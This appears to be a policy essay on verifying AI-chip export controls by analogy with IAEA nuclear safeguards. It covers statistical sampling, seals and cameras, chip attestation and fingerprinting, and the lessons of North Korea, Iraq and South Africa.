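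A smuggler might rent out a rack of servers in a forbidden country for 90 days and then bring it back. Four audits a year on known dates would not catch this if the servers were back for each one. If the four dates were random, the chance of at least one falling within the 90 days would be 1 − (275/365)⁴, or about 68 per cent. If the servers never came back, every later audit that looked for them would find them missing.

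Inspectors have to give less notice than an operator would need to undo a diversion. A day's notice might be acceptable for a reactor whose fuel takes weeks to move, but a company could bring servers from Singapore to Johor in an afternoon. As Rehman objects, the Chip Security Act doesn't require its "periodic" audits to be random or at short notice, but Commerce could still require this in its rules.

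Random visits are harder to arrange because they interrupt the operator's work and inspectors need visas and permission to enter the site at any time. When the IAEA plans its work in a state, it considers whether the state can accommodate short-notice inspections. BIS would need similar permission from other governments, or a clause in each sales contract that lets its auditors in.

### Sampling 10,000 declared chips

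Suppose a cloud company declares 10,000 chips and a verifier wants a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss.

| Missing chips | Chips to check |
|---|---|
| 500 | 60 |
| 50 | 582 |
| 5 | 4,508 |

If a company declares 10,000 chips and 500 are missing, a verifier who checks 60 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of detecting the loss. For the same chance of detecting a loss of 50, the verifier needs almost ten times as many checks, and to detect a loss of five, it must check nearly half the fleet. The sample needed is roughly three divided by the missing share, so about 60 checks are enough when 5 per cent of the chips are missing, whether the company declares 10,000 or a million.

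Smugglers can exploit this by taking a few chips from each of many companies. Suppose a ring controls ten companies with 10,000 chips each and takes 50 from every one. Sixty checks at a single company have only a 26 per cent chance of finding a missing chip, but sixty at each of the ten have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 500 missing chips. The verifier should therefore plan its sample across companies, as the IAEA plans across a state, and return to check many more chips wherever the first sample finds any missing.

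All of these calculations require a complete list of declared chips and a random sample chosen by the verifier, not the owner. According to Rehman, the Chip Security Act would allow but not require Commerce to keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Without that record, officials could sample only from lists the companies gave them.

### What would be a significant quantity of chips?

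The verifier must decide how large a loss matters before choosing between 60 checks and 582. For plutonium, the amount needed to make a bomb provides a rough answer. AI chips have no such natural threshold, because a company with twice as many chips can do twice as much work.

BIS came close to setting one in January 2025. Its "AI diffusion" rule would have let buyers in most countries obtain the equivalent of about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips a year without a licence. The government abandoned the rule that May, before companies had to comply with it. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a policy proposal from rebuilding.tech, also uses a limit of 1,700 and would make part of that allowance conditional on a security certificate. It adds that the limit could be higher or lower, which suggests the number has no firm technical basis.

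An exemption for small buyers differs from a significant quantity because it is set at the point below which a licence isn't worth the paperwork, rather than at the amount whose loss could do serious harm.

One way to estimate that loss is to start from a model that would cause concern. If training it takes *C* arithmetic operations, each chip performs *s* operations a second and the training lasts *t* seconds, the number of chips required is

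*C*/(*s* × *t*).

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. Reaching the EU's threshold would therefore take about 3,200 H100s running for 90 days, or about 800 running for a year. A verifier that takes longer to notice missing chips thus has to worry about smaller losses.

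The number of chips needed also depends on the hardware. One of Nvidia's Blackwell chips is more than twice as fast as an H100, so about 1,400 could do the same training in 90 days. BIS accounted for this in the diffusion rule by setting the limit in total processing performance, a measure of computing power, instead of a number of chips, so the same allowance would have covered only about 750 Blackwells.

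A limit on computing power would still need regular revision. Better training methods reduce the operations needed to reach a given level of ability, so a threshold meant to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach would have to fall over time. Leading developers train with far more than 10²⁵ operations, and the threshold would rise if the aim were to stop a rival from matching them. A verifier would have to decide which outcome it wanted to prevent before setting the threshold.

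Estimated smuggling is far above any of these thresholds. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The yearly average is about 130 times the 1,700-chip allowance. A scheme that could reliably detect only losses of several thousand chips or more would still be a large improvement.

### CSET's comparison of pings and inspections

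*Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, examines how BIS might check chip locations. When CSET discussed the results in October 2026, Feldgoise said the study had reviewed five types of methods: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and ping-based location verification.

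The researchers required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and concluded that only physical inspections and pings currently meet all four criteria. Some of the other methods were inaccurate or hard to verify, and all of them fell short on security. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns, for example, that an owner could stage a video walkthrough or use AI to generate a false one.

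CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling what pings and physical inspections would cost in each and how many diverted chips each method would be expected to detect. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This suggests that the ranking does not depend on one guess about costs or smuggling rates, although anything the model leaves out is missing from every scenario.

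Measuring diverted chips found per dollar favours pings over physical inspection. If 500 of 10,000 chips are missing, a random physical sample of 60 will include three of them on average, while pinging every chip could flag all 500. But those 60 checks have a 95 per cent chance of revealing that something is wrong, which is what IAEA sampling is designed to do and may be enough to start an investigation.

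Pings also need equipment that is not yet in place everywhere. According to the R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), CSET estimated that 39 to 500 trusted servers would be needed. CSET also considered three ways to make a chip sign its replies. Signing in ordinary software is the cheapest and least secure. Building it into the hardware is the most secure but would not cover chips already in use. CSET recommended the intermediate option, a firmware change, which relies on a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the chip that holds its secret keys. Some controlled chips do not have one.

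Mark Dalton, who wrote the think tank R Street's critique, argues that the change could make chips less safe. The isolated area exists to protect customers' data, and a new network connection to it would give attackers a way in. Dalton also points out that attackers could flood the trusted servers with traffic or interfere with network delays. Since delay can only make a chip look farther away, these attacks would waste inspectors' time more than they would hide smuggling. The risk to customers' data is harder to dismiss, and a count of diverted chips per dollar does not include it.

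Stolen keys could be a bigger problem for pings. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* notes that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. An ordinary computer in Johor could then answer on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen, and even hourly checks of every chip would not reveal the fraud. Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by small physical differences in their hardware instead. Their method re-identified up to 100 per cent of chips, but only in small-scale tests.

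### Dividing the work

Feldgoise recommends pings as the main method and physical inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results. IAPS suggests a similar order, with timing checks first and a video or on-site inspection if they show an anomaly. But if inspectors visited only after a suspicious ping, a smuggler who used stolen keys to pass the pings would never be inspected. Inspectors therefore also need to check some chips that have passed.

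Suppose a company declares 10,000 chips, of which 7,000 reply correctly, 100 should reply but do not, and 2,900 are older models that cannot sign a message.

| Group | Chips | Physical checks | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid replies | 7,000 | 60 at random | A 95 per cent chance of finding fraud that affects 350 chips or more |
| No reply | 100 | Up to 100 | To account for every one |
| Unable to reply | 2,900 | 169 at random | A 95 per cent chance of finding a loss of 50 |

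That makes at most 329 physical checks. Without pings, inspectors would need 582 to look for a loss of 50 among all 10,000 chips. The difference would grow as the company replaced its older chips. It would also be larger if the company could switch on most of the silent chips when asked, since inspectors would then have to look for only the few that remained.

The 60 chips in the first group need a test that does not depend on the network. An inspector could pick chips that had replied that morning, find them in the racks and connect to each one directly. If a computer had answered with a stolen key, the inspector would find no matching chip. After even one such case, the verifier could no longer rely on the company's other valid replies and would have to physically inspect a much larger sample.

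IAPS points out that pings give a verifier almost no information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Inspectors could open a sample of the crates and check the chips inside, but they would have to repeat the work at the next visit unless they could tell that nobody had touched the crates since.

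## Seals, cameras and remote monitoring

The IAEA faces the same problem with nuclear material, which can sit in a store for years. After measuring it, inspectors fit seals, cameras or sensors so that at the next visit they can tell whether anyone has touched it. They are trying to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that nobody has moved or altered an item since an inspector verified it.

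Sealing a store saves inspectors a great deal of work. In a store of 200 plutonium containers, they have to measure 88 for a 90 per cent chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity. Twelve monthly visits would take 1,056 measurements a year. If nobody needs to enter the store, the inspectors can measure 88 containers once, seal the door and check the seal on the other eleven visits. That saves 968 measurements, exposes the inspectors to less radiation and interrupts the operator less.

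A seal preserves only what inspectors have already established. If their January inspection had a 10 per cent chance of missing a theft, finding the seal intact in December does not reduce that chance. The IAEA also seals some material it has not yet measured, so that nobody can change it unnoticed before an inspector measures it.

### What the devices record

The metal cap seal is a small case that closes over the ends of a wire looped through a container's fastening. An inspector removes the seal and takes it back to Vienna, where staff compare the scratches and solder smears inside the cap with pictures taken before the seal was installed. The marks are random, so they are hard to forge. Staff were checking about 20,000 of these seals a year when the IAEA published its equipment handbook in 2011.

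An inspector can check a fibre-optic seal for tampering on the spot. The seal's loop is a bundle of plastic fibres, and closing the seal fixes their ends in a random arrangement. The inspector shines a light through the loop and compares the pattern of bright dots with a picture taken at installation.

An electronic seal also keeps a log. The model in the handbook sends a pulse of light around a fibre loop about eight times a second and records the date, time and duration of every opening. The fibre is 9 micrometres thick, and the IAEA knew of no way to cut and rejoin it between two pulses.

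The IAEA sets its cameras to take pictures often enough that at least two will show an item during its removal, which also reveals the direction of travel. If a crane needs ten minutes to lift a fuel assembly out of a pond, a picture every five minutes is enough. One battery-powered model could run for 100 days and store 150,000 pictures, enough for about one a minute over that period.

Some material moves through places inspectors cannot enter. CANDU reactors, a Canadian design, change their fuel while running, so inspectors cannot wait for a shutdown to count it. Radiation detectors near the core detect each fuel bundle as it comes out, and others on the route to the storage pond count the bundles and record their direction. Whitlock, in a Brazilian radiation journal, traces these monitors to Canadian-supported work that began in the late 1970s.

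Many devices now send their data to Vienna or a regional office. The IAEA has used remote monitoring routinely since 1997, and the number of connected systems rose from 6 in 1999 to 233 in 2010. The devices also send data on their own condition. Without that data, a camera that failed the day after an inspection would leave a gap in surveillance until the next inspection.

| Device | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
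|---|---|---|
| Metal cap seal | Whether anyone opened the container since the last visit | When they did so; the result also has to wait for a check in Vienna |
| Fibre-optic seal | The same, on the spot | When someone opened it |
| Electronic seal | When someone opened the loop, and for how long | What they did inside |
| Camera | What moved, and in which direction | Anything that happened in the dark or out of view |
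| Radiation monitor | That radioactive material passed a point | Material that took another route |
| Remote transmission | That the other devices are still working | The cause, if the data stop |

### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof

IAEA seals are designed to be tamper-evident, not to keep people out. Anyone with a pair of pliers can cut a metal seal, but opening one leaves traces an inspector can recognise. A tamper-evident device only has to be very hard to open and close again without leaving a trace. This is much more achievable than making a tamper-proof device, which would have to withstand every attack, even by a government with unlimited time and full control of the building. Tamper-evident devices deter people who need to cheat secretly, but they do not stop a government that is willing to be caught.

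Inspectors examine the container and the wire as well as the seal, because a thief might leave the seal intact and cut through the back of the container. The IAEA also has a laser scanner that maps the cracks, pits and dents in a container's surface, so inspectors can tell whether someone has cut it open and welded it shut again.

A broken seal does not prove that anyone took material, because workers sometimes break seals by accident or in an emergency. The IAEA expects a report of any such break by the fastest means available. Its glossary states that only verifying the material itself can finally resolve the case.

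### Trusting instruments in the operator's building

An IAEA camera may spend months in a building run by people with a reason to falsify its pictures. The agency therefore has independent specialists look for weaknesses in its seals and unattended monitors before it relies on them. The devices sign their data with secret keys, so reviewers in Vienna can tell which camera took a picture and whether anyone has altered it.

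The electronic seal protects its keys with a tamper-indicating enclosure. A foil of fine wires lines the inside of the case, and small switches detect any opening. If someone drills into the case, the seal erases its keys and can no longer produce a valid signature. An emergency battery that lasts about ten years keeps this protection working when the main batteries are flat.

A valid signature does not prove that the scene the camera recorded was real. Someone could hold a photograph in front of the lens, and the camera would sign a picture of the photograph. In 2011 the IAEA was developing a laser rangefinder to detect this kind of trick.

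Inspectors sometimes share equipment with the operator, which makes independence harder to protect. At one plant, the operator owns a network of 142 neutron detectors that tracks plutonium powder through a processing area, and the IAEA uses extra authentication measures to validate the results. The agency authorises shared equipment for particular cases, under written procedures. If someone compromises a security-critical part of any device, the IAEA can't draw independent conclusions from that device's data.

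States can also ask for copies of some monitoring data. Under an automated system introduced in 2009, the operator or state authority had to submit an encrypted declaration before the IAEA released the data for that facility. Otherwise, an operator could write a declaration to match the data. Chip owners should likewise have to list their chips before they learn which ones responded to a challenge.

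### North Korea in 2002 and 2009

Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its 5-megawatt reactor and its reprocessing plant at Yongbyon. IAEA inspectors stayed there continuously to confirm that both remained shut down. More than 8,000 used fuel rods, containing a significant amount of plutonium, lay in the reactor's storage pond under seals and cameras.

In October 2002 the US government reported that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme. On 12 December North Korea announced it was lifting the freeze. It asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras, and said it would remove them itself if the IAEA did not. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, urged North Korea to leave them in place. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) records what followed.

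| Date | What North Korea did |
|---|---|
| 21 December | Cut most of the seals at the reactor and disabled monitoring equipment |
| 22 December | Cut all the seals and disabled all the cameras at the fuel pond |
| 23 December | Cut seals at the fuel factory |
| 23 and 24 December | Removed seals and disabled cameras at the reprocessing plant |
| 27 December | Told the IAEA that its inspectors should leave |

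The seals worked as designed, but they did not protect the nuclear material. Because its inspectors were on the site, the IAEA quickly learned that North Korea had broken them, but the inspectors had no power to intervene. By 30 December, ElBaradei had to report that the agency could no longer verify that North Korea had not diverted nuclear material.

According to an IAEA account from January 2003, the inspectors took home the cut seals and the recordings from 15 cameras, which North Korean staff had covered and turned to face the wall. The recordings could help confirm that the rods were in the pond until 22 December, but they could not show where the rods went afterwards.

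North Korea readmitted inspectors in 2007. PBS (2008) reported that it had by then tested a nuclear explosive using material from the Yongbyon reactor. In September 2008 it had the seals and cameras removed from the reprocessing plant and barred inspectors from the building. The IAEA lost continuity of knowledge there but kept it at the other sites it was still monitoring.

After the United Nations condemned a North Korean rocket launch, North Korea ended all cooperation with the IAEA on 14 April 2009. Inspectors removed their seals and switched off the cameras the next day, and left the country on 16 April, according to the IAEA (2009). A diplomat quoted in International Business Times' *U.N. monitors exit plutonium site on N.Korea's demand* called it "essentially a replay of 2002".

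Outsiders have since had to rely on satellite images, radioactive traces in the air and seismic data. Georgia Tech's *What happens when a country seeks to develop a peaceful nuclear energy* warns that inspectors who regain access may still be unable to work out what happened while they had no access. It also discusses Iran's removal of IAEA cameras in 2025.

### Re-establishing a baseline

After a break, inspectors have to verify the material again and then fit new seals and cameras. ElBaradei asked North Korea to allow both. The amount of work depends on how much the broken seal covered. If someone breaks the seal on the door of the store with 200 containers, the inspectors have to make another 88 measurements. If they had also sealed every container, and only three of those seals were broken, they could measure just those three containers. Individual seals take time to fit and check, but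 they leave much less to remeasure after a break.

The IAEA tries to avoid remeasuring material that is very hard to reach, so it safeguards that material with two devices that work on different principles, such as a seal and a camera. Suppose each device has a 2 per cent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both will fail is 0.04 per cent. The chance would be higher if a single event, such as a power cut, could disable both, so the IAEA chooses devices that do not share a cause of failure.

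A new baseline shows only what material is present on the day it is measured. If every container is there with the right contents, the gap in monitoring probably did little harm, because any stolen plutonium would be missing. If material is missing, inspectors have to reconstruct events from operating records and waste, as they tried to do in North Korea in 1992. At a reactor, doubt remains even if all the declared fuel stayed on the site, because the operator could have used the gap to make plutonium in undeclared uranium.

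Chips have a similar problem. After a gap in monitoring, an inspector can find a chip in its rack, connect to it and confirm its identity, which is easier than measuring plutonium. But the chip may have spent the gap training a model for a forbidden user, and it would carry no physical trace of the work. The verifier could only calculate the most computation the chips could have done. For example, 1,000 H100s that went unobserved for 90 days, running at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, could have performed about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

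### Who controls the key, the firmware and the server

On-chip attestation resembles an unattended monitor in an operator's building, because the chip sends signed data without anyone from the verifier present. The main difference is who controls the equipment. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that Nvidia's attestation requires trust in the vendor's own key hierarchy. The table compares an IAEA camera with a chip that a verifier checks through Nvidia's attestation service.

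| Part | IAEA camera | AI chip | What could go wrong with the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | The IAEA | The chip's owner | The owner opens it and attacks the key |
| Secret key | The IAEA | Nvidia installs it | Someone keeps a copy and signs for a chip that is elsewhere |
| Firmware | The IAEA tests and authorises it | Nvidia writes and approves it | An approved version contains a flaw that allows false replies |
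| Server that checks replies | The IAEA | Nvidia | The server reports a pass for a chip that failed |

The server is the easiest part to fix. Checking a signature requires only public information, so BIS could send the challenges, time the replies and verify the signatures on its own machines instead of accepting a summary from Nvidia's dashboard. BIS could also follow the IAEA's example and have independent specialists test the firmware for weaknesses. The key is harder to fix, because someone has to put it in the chip at the factory, and the verifier has to trust that nobody kept a copy.

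A verifier could avoid some of this dependence by using separate equipment. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues discuss a scheme for installing narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres. They think states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. The equipment would be closer to an IAEA camera because the verifier could choose and test it, but someone would have to build it and persuade data-centre owners to allow it in.

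### Tamper evidence as the standard for chips

The chip's owner is the most obvious threat because the owner has physical access to the chip. Tee and Happel point out that Nvidia did not design the features that protect its keys to resist advanced attacks by someone with that access.

Ansari (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Chester, argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that chips can be useful for verification without being tamper-proof. Ansari proposes tamper-evident assurance on the IAEA's model, with requirements that depend on the adversary. The protection has to make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and well-resourced private groups, and it has to ensure that any attack by a government with specialist laboratories leaves evidence for inspectors to find.

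The argument depends on physical attacks being slow. An attacker has to work on one chip at a time, and Ansari considers it economically implausible that even a government would attack thousands of them. If a smuggler earns an extra $10,000 by selling a chip in a forbidden country, but extracting its key costs $15,000, the smuggler will not do it. A government might pay that for a few chips, but it would need about 3,200 H100s to reach the EU's threshold in 90 days. Extracting their keys would add $48 million and a great deal of laboratory work.

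This reasoning fails if one attack works on many chips. A flaw in the firmware might let an attacker fake replies from every chip that runs that firmware. Ansari thinks the more serious threat from governments is sabotage in the supply chain, such as a hidden weakness added during design or manufacturing, because it could affect an entire production run.

Tamper evidence also has no value unless somebody examines the chip. A smuggler could send a chip abroad and leave a computer at the site to answer remote checks with the chip's key. The site would still pass every remote check, and an inspector would have to visit to see the empty slot. Ansari's standard therefore requires some physical inspections, however good the attestation is.

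Current AI chips have nothing equivalent to the electronic seal's self-erasing case. Engineers have proposed enclosures that would wipe a chip's secrets or permanently disable it if they detected an intrusion. Ansari reports that strong physical security could take several years to develop, and that early versions might have to settle for weaker protection. The enclosure would probably need its own battery, because an attacker could otherwise wait until the chip was unplugged to break in.

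### Identifying a GPU by its physical fingerprint

Another approach is to identify the chip by something in it that nobody can copy. The IAEA does this with uranium cylinders. A portable laser device records the microscopic irregularities in a cylinder's surface, and a fixed one later identifies the cylinder as it moves between process areas.

Tee and Happel tried to find a similar fingerprint in GPUs, using software alone. Their program makes the many processing units inside a GPU race to increase a shared counter, and records the order in which they reach it. Small manufacturing differences between chips affect the order. A starting number, called a seed, changes the conditions of the race, so each seed produces a different fingerprint. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would record its fingerprints for many seeds. The verifier would later send one of those seeds and compare the reply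 with the record. It would use each seed only once, so that an owner could not resend an old answer.

The researchers tested the program on 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs rented through a cloud provider. They ran it ten times with each of two seeds on every GPU, for 480 runs in all. They used eight of every ten runs as the record and tried to identify the GPU from the other two. A single run matched the right GPU 98.8 per cent of the time. When they took the better match from a pair of runs, they identified every GPU correctly.

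These results show that GPUs of the same model can differ measurably, but the test was small. If the single-run error rate stayed the same in a fleet of 7,000 chips, about 84 honest chips would fail each check. The rate could easily be worse, because 7,000 chips include many more nearly identical pairs than 24 do. Tee and Happel have not yet established whether a fingerprint survives transport, temperature changes or being switched off and on, all of which a chip goes through between the factory and a data centre.

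Timing is a bigger obstacle to using the fingerprint to locate a chip. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, while a signal travelling at the speed of light needs about 17 milliseconds to get from Singapore to Shenzhen and back. An owner who could make the program run 0.6 per cent faster would save enough time to hide that distance. Tee and Happel recognise that an owner might speed up the program, for example by running the chip above its normal speed. A much shorter test would help, as would one that nobody could speed up.

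The manufacturer would also have to record enough seeds to last for years. Daily checks for five years would require 1,825 seeds. At eight runs per seed, recording them would occupy each chip for nearly 12 hours before sale. Weekly checks would cut that to less than two hours.

The method is also secure only if nobody can predict a chip's fingerprint without having the chip. Tee and Happel have not shown this, and they expect that doing so would take repeated rounds of attack and improvement. They suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs, so that an attacker who defeated the known ones might still be caught by a new one. For now, a fingerprint could give an inspector a second way to recognise a chip, but it could not replace the signed reply.

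### Chips in transit and storage

Physical seals could cover the periods when a chip is switched off and neither attestation nor fingerprinting works, such as a server's journey from a factory in Taiwan to Johor.

At the factory, someone independent of the buyer would record the identity of each chip in a server, close the crate and seal it. An inspector in Johor would check the seal before anyone opened the crate. The IAEA lets operators or state officials attach its electronic seals as long as inspectors verify the seals before removal. Under a similar rule, the server maker could attach the seal, and an inspector would be needed only when the crate arrived.

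An intact seal would show that nobody had taken the chips out of their crate and used them on the way, which a ping on arrival could not show. If a crate took six weeks to make a one-week journey, a signed reply from Johor would establish only that the chips had arrived. They might have spent five weeks running in Shenzhen. An intact seal would rule that out, so the detour would matter much less.

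But a smuggler could take a sealed crate to another country without breaking the seal. The IAEA sometimes runs a seal between a heavy storage container and an immovable object, so that nobody can move the container without breaking the seal. A warehouse could secure a cabinet of spare chips to the building in the same way. A company with 40 spares could lock them in the cabinet after an inspector had checked them, and later inspectors could examine one or two seals instead of asking the company to switch on all 40.

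Seals would be less practical in a working data centre, where technicians often open racks to replace faulty parts. They would break a single-use seal so often that inspectors would learn little from it. An electronic seal would record each opening, and an inspector could compare the log with the company's repair records. If the owner had a plausible reason to open the rack, a seal on the rack door might not reveal that someone had removed two of a server's eight chips, but a seal on the server's case could.

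Cameras have the same limitation. The IAEA finds them most effective in storage areas, where few people have any reason to move things. In a data centre, they would work better at the loading dock than in the server hall, and would reveal less about the owner's business. If wheeling a server across the dock takes two minutes, one picture a minute would capture it twice. The verifier would still have to know that the server had been in the building, because a camera cannot record equipment removed before the camera was installed.

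## Finding what was never declared

Inspectors can count, weigh, seal and photograph only what they know about. Suppose a cloud company owns 12,000 AI chips but declares 10,000. A verifier challenges all 10,000, then visits the data centre and finds every one in its rack. The company's accounts also balance, because the other 2,000 chips were never recorded. Checking the 10,000 again would not reveal the others, because the verifier selects chips from the declared list.

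The company's declaration is correct because everything in it is true, but it isn't complete because it leaves something out. Former IAEA staff told PNNL that they settled on the words "correct" and "complete" in Hans Blix's office, after a long discussion in which they decided that correctness did not imply completeness. By then they had seen that Iraq had built undeclared facilities next to the buildings they inspected.

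### Iraq before 1991

Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969. Twice a year, IAEA inspectors checked two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. Thorne (1992), who led one of the teams that later searched the country, writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that these areas took up little more than a quarter of the site. According to Physics Today, Iraqi officials said they had decided on a secret enrichment programme after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor at Tuwaitha in 1981. The routine inspections continued throughout. A British minister told Parliament that the IAEA's reports had shown no significant diversion of safeguarded material, and that Iraq had circumvented safeguards anyway (Hansard, 1991).

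After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare all its weapons-usable nuclear material and related equipment, and gave the IAEA much wider powers to search. On 18 April 1991 Iraq denied having any such material, but nine days later it admitted to having some.

The first team arrived in May and soon located most of the safeguarded material Iraq had declared. Iraq had buried its irradiated highly enriched uranium in farmland during the bombing, but Iraqi staff showed the inspectors the pits and helped them measure the uranium.

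The other buildings at Tuwaitha were more suspicious. Someone had stripped out the equipment, damaged some buildings further after the air raids and scattered debris from elsewhere to cover the traces. Iraq said it had made transformers at Tarmiya, a separate site, but inspectors noticed that the plant had needed a huge supply of electricity and had rows of identical distribution cabinets, which did not fit that explanation.

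Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs outside Tuwaitha just after the team had left. Experts who had worked on the American atomic bomb project studied the inspectors' pictures of Tarmiya, and the programme became clear. The discs were magnets for calutrons, which enrich uranium by bending a beam of charged atoms so that the lighter ones curve more sharply. The United States had abandoned the method decades earlier as inefficient. Thorne concludes that inspectors should not rule out a technique just because it is obsolete.

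The second team went to a military camp to find the magnets, but Iraq kept the team out for three days, and by then the magnets were gone. The inspectors then went to another camp without warning. While guards argued with them at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with equipment.

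On 7 July Iraq declared work on three methods of enrichment and on separating plutonium. It also revealed nearly 400 tonnes of previously unreported natural uranium, equal to almost 40 significant quantities. Some had come from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and Iraq had extracted some from phosphate ore while making fertiliser. In September another team of inspectors found papers in central Baghdad describing work on an implosion bomb. Iraqi officials kept the inspectors in a car park for days for refusing to hand the papers back.

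More measurements of the declared fuel would have revealed none of this. The inspectors had to enter other buildings, notice an implausible power supply, and get photographs from foreign governments, all of which was possible only because Iraq had lost a war.

### South Africa's fifteen years of records

South Africa's case was almost the reverse. The country joined the NPT in 1991, and its safeguards agreement took effect that September. Its initial report included hundreds of kilograms of enriched uranium, and other governments wanted to know whether it had declared everything. The IAEA's General Conference asked the agency to find out.

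A team had to work out how much enriched uranium the country's plants should have produced. An enrichment plant splits uranium into a small enriched stream and a large depleted one, called tails. The process neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so

uranium-235 in product = uranium-235 in feed − uranium-235 in tails.

For example, 100 tonnes of natural uranium contain about 711 kg of uranium-235. If the tails contain 399 kg, the enriched uranium should contain the other 312 kg. A declaration of 250 kg would leave 62 kg unexplained. However, a 10 per cent error in the tails figure would shift the result by about 40 kg, more than one and a half significant quantities.

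The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reports an apparent discrepancy in the material balances of both of the country's enrichment plants. The managers had measured the valuable product carefully but had no formal programme for controlling measurements of the tails, which they considered nearly worthless.

The team therefore needed evidence that did not depend on the tails. South Africa first offered the operating records of its pilot plant, and the IAEA asked for more, including electricity consumption. A plant that secretly ran longer or harder would have used more power. The power figures went back only to 1980. But the plant had made no enriched uranium between August 1979 and July 1981, so the figures covered all its production of highly enriched uranium except the first 19 months. The IAEA compared the power figures with records of which stages had been running, what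 went in and what came out, and found them consistent with the declared production.

South Africa could have forged the records. One inspector told PNNL that the team reconstructed the operations with hand calculators and came to recognise the habits of individual record-keepers, which would have been very hard to fake. The FBI and agencies in other countries also tested samples of the paper and ink, and the dates they found matched those on the records. The team was fortunate that South Africa had kept fifteen years of records, because safeguards agreements require operators to keep them for only five.

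In September 1992 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that South Africa's declared inventory was incomplete. Six months later President F. W. de Klerk announced that the country had built and then dismantled six nuclear weapons (Pabian 1995, *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program*).

The announcement was consistent with South Africa's accounts, because the country had melted down the uranium from the weapons and included it in its initial report. According to Demetrius Perricos, who led the inspectors, South Africa had far more highly enriched uranium than it could have needed for its research reactor, so the agency would have had to raise the matter anyway. But in 1992 the team had visited a military site in the Kalahari Desert, taken samples in and around a shed there, and reported no evidence of nuclear testing. It was a nuclear test site, and inspectors later filled it with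 sand and cement. The inspectors had accounted for all the material without learning what South Africa had used it for. Similarly, a complete register of AI chips would not show what the chips had been used for.

The investigation also relied on a government that wanted the IAEA to succeed. South Africa promised access at any time and place, but it refused to name the foreign suppliers of some of its uranium and withheld the shipping documents, so the agency could not compare those imports with the sellers' records.

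### The additional protocol

The IAEA could not expect every state to cooperate as willingly as South Africa or to be as powerless to refuse as Iraq. In 1997 its Board of Governors approved a standard text for the additional protocol. Accepting the protocol is voluntary, but a state that does so must describe much more than its nuclear material.

| The state must declare | What the IAEA can look for |
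|---|---|
| Every building on a nuclear site, and its use | Buildings that do not match their description, like those at Tuwaitha |
| Fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material | Early work on centrifuges or lasers |
| Workshops that make equipment such as centrifuge parts | More equipment than the declared plants need |
| Uranium mines and ore mills | Uranium that never reaches the accounts |
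| Exports of specialised nuclear equipment | A buyer with no declared plant that could use it |
| Plans for the next ten years | Purchases or research that do not fit the plans |

The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access" to places outside the routine programme. They normally give 24 hours' notice, but if they are already at a nuclear site for an inspection, they can see any other building there with two hours' notice. They can also ask to take samples elsewhere in the country. If the state cannot let them in, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them in another way, for instance by offering a neighbouring location. The state may cover equipment or restrict the route to protect commercial secrets, as long as the inspectors can still answer their question.

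The IAEA maintains that it would have prevented Iraq from developing most of its secret activities at Tuwaitha with this authority. That is plausible for buildings a short walk from the inspected reactors, but less convincing for Tarmiya, because inspectors would first have needed a reason to go there.

### Particles, pictures and outside information

Environmental sampling can provide such a reason. Plants that handle uranium release microscopic particles, which settle on floors and ledges and are very hard to clean away completely. An inspector wipes surfaces with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory finds individual particles on it and measures their isotopes. A uranium particle a thousandth of a millimetre across weighs a few trillionths of a gram but contains more than ten billion atoms, enough for the laboratory to tell 4 per cent enrichment from 60 per cent. If a state declares that a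 plant has never enriched uranium above 5 per cent, one particle at 60 per cent contradicts the declaration.

Environmental sampling cannot show how much nuclear material was present, and a particle may have arrived on second-hand equipment. A detection therefore only gives the IAEA grounds to demand an explanation, as it did at undeclared locations in Iran, and the IAEA must then test that explanation.

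Satellite pictures are most useful alongside the protocol's list of buildings. An analyst can see a new hall, a heavy power line or a second fence, then check whether the declared use explains it. Pictures do not show what is inside a building, but trade data can fill part of that gap. Iraq ran a large procurement network abroad, so its suppliers held evidence of equipment it had never declared. Analysts also read scientific papers and company websites for signs of research that a state has not mentioned.

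Other governments supply intelligence, which was decisive in Iraq. Their information can be wrong, and they may have an interest in accusing a rival, so the IAEA checks it against its own evidence before relying on it.

### Evaluating the whole state

All this information is most useful when the same people consider it together. A purchase of strong steel tubes, a new power line and a paper on fast-spinning rotors might each have an innocent explanation, but a centrifuge plant would explain all three. The IAEA has evaluated states as a whole since the early 1990s and now calls this the state-level concept.

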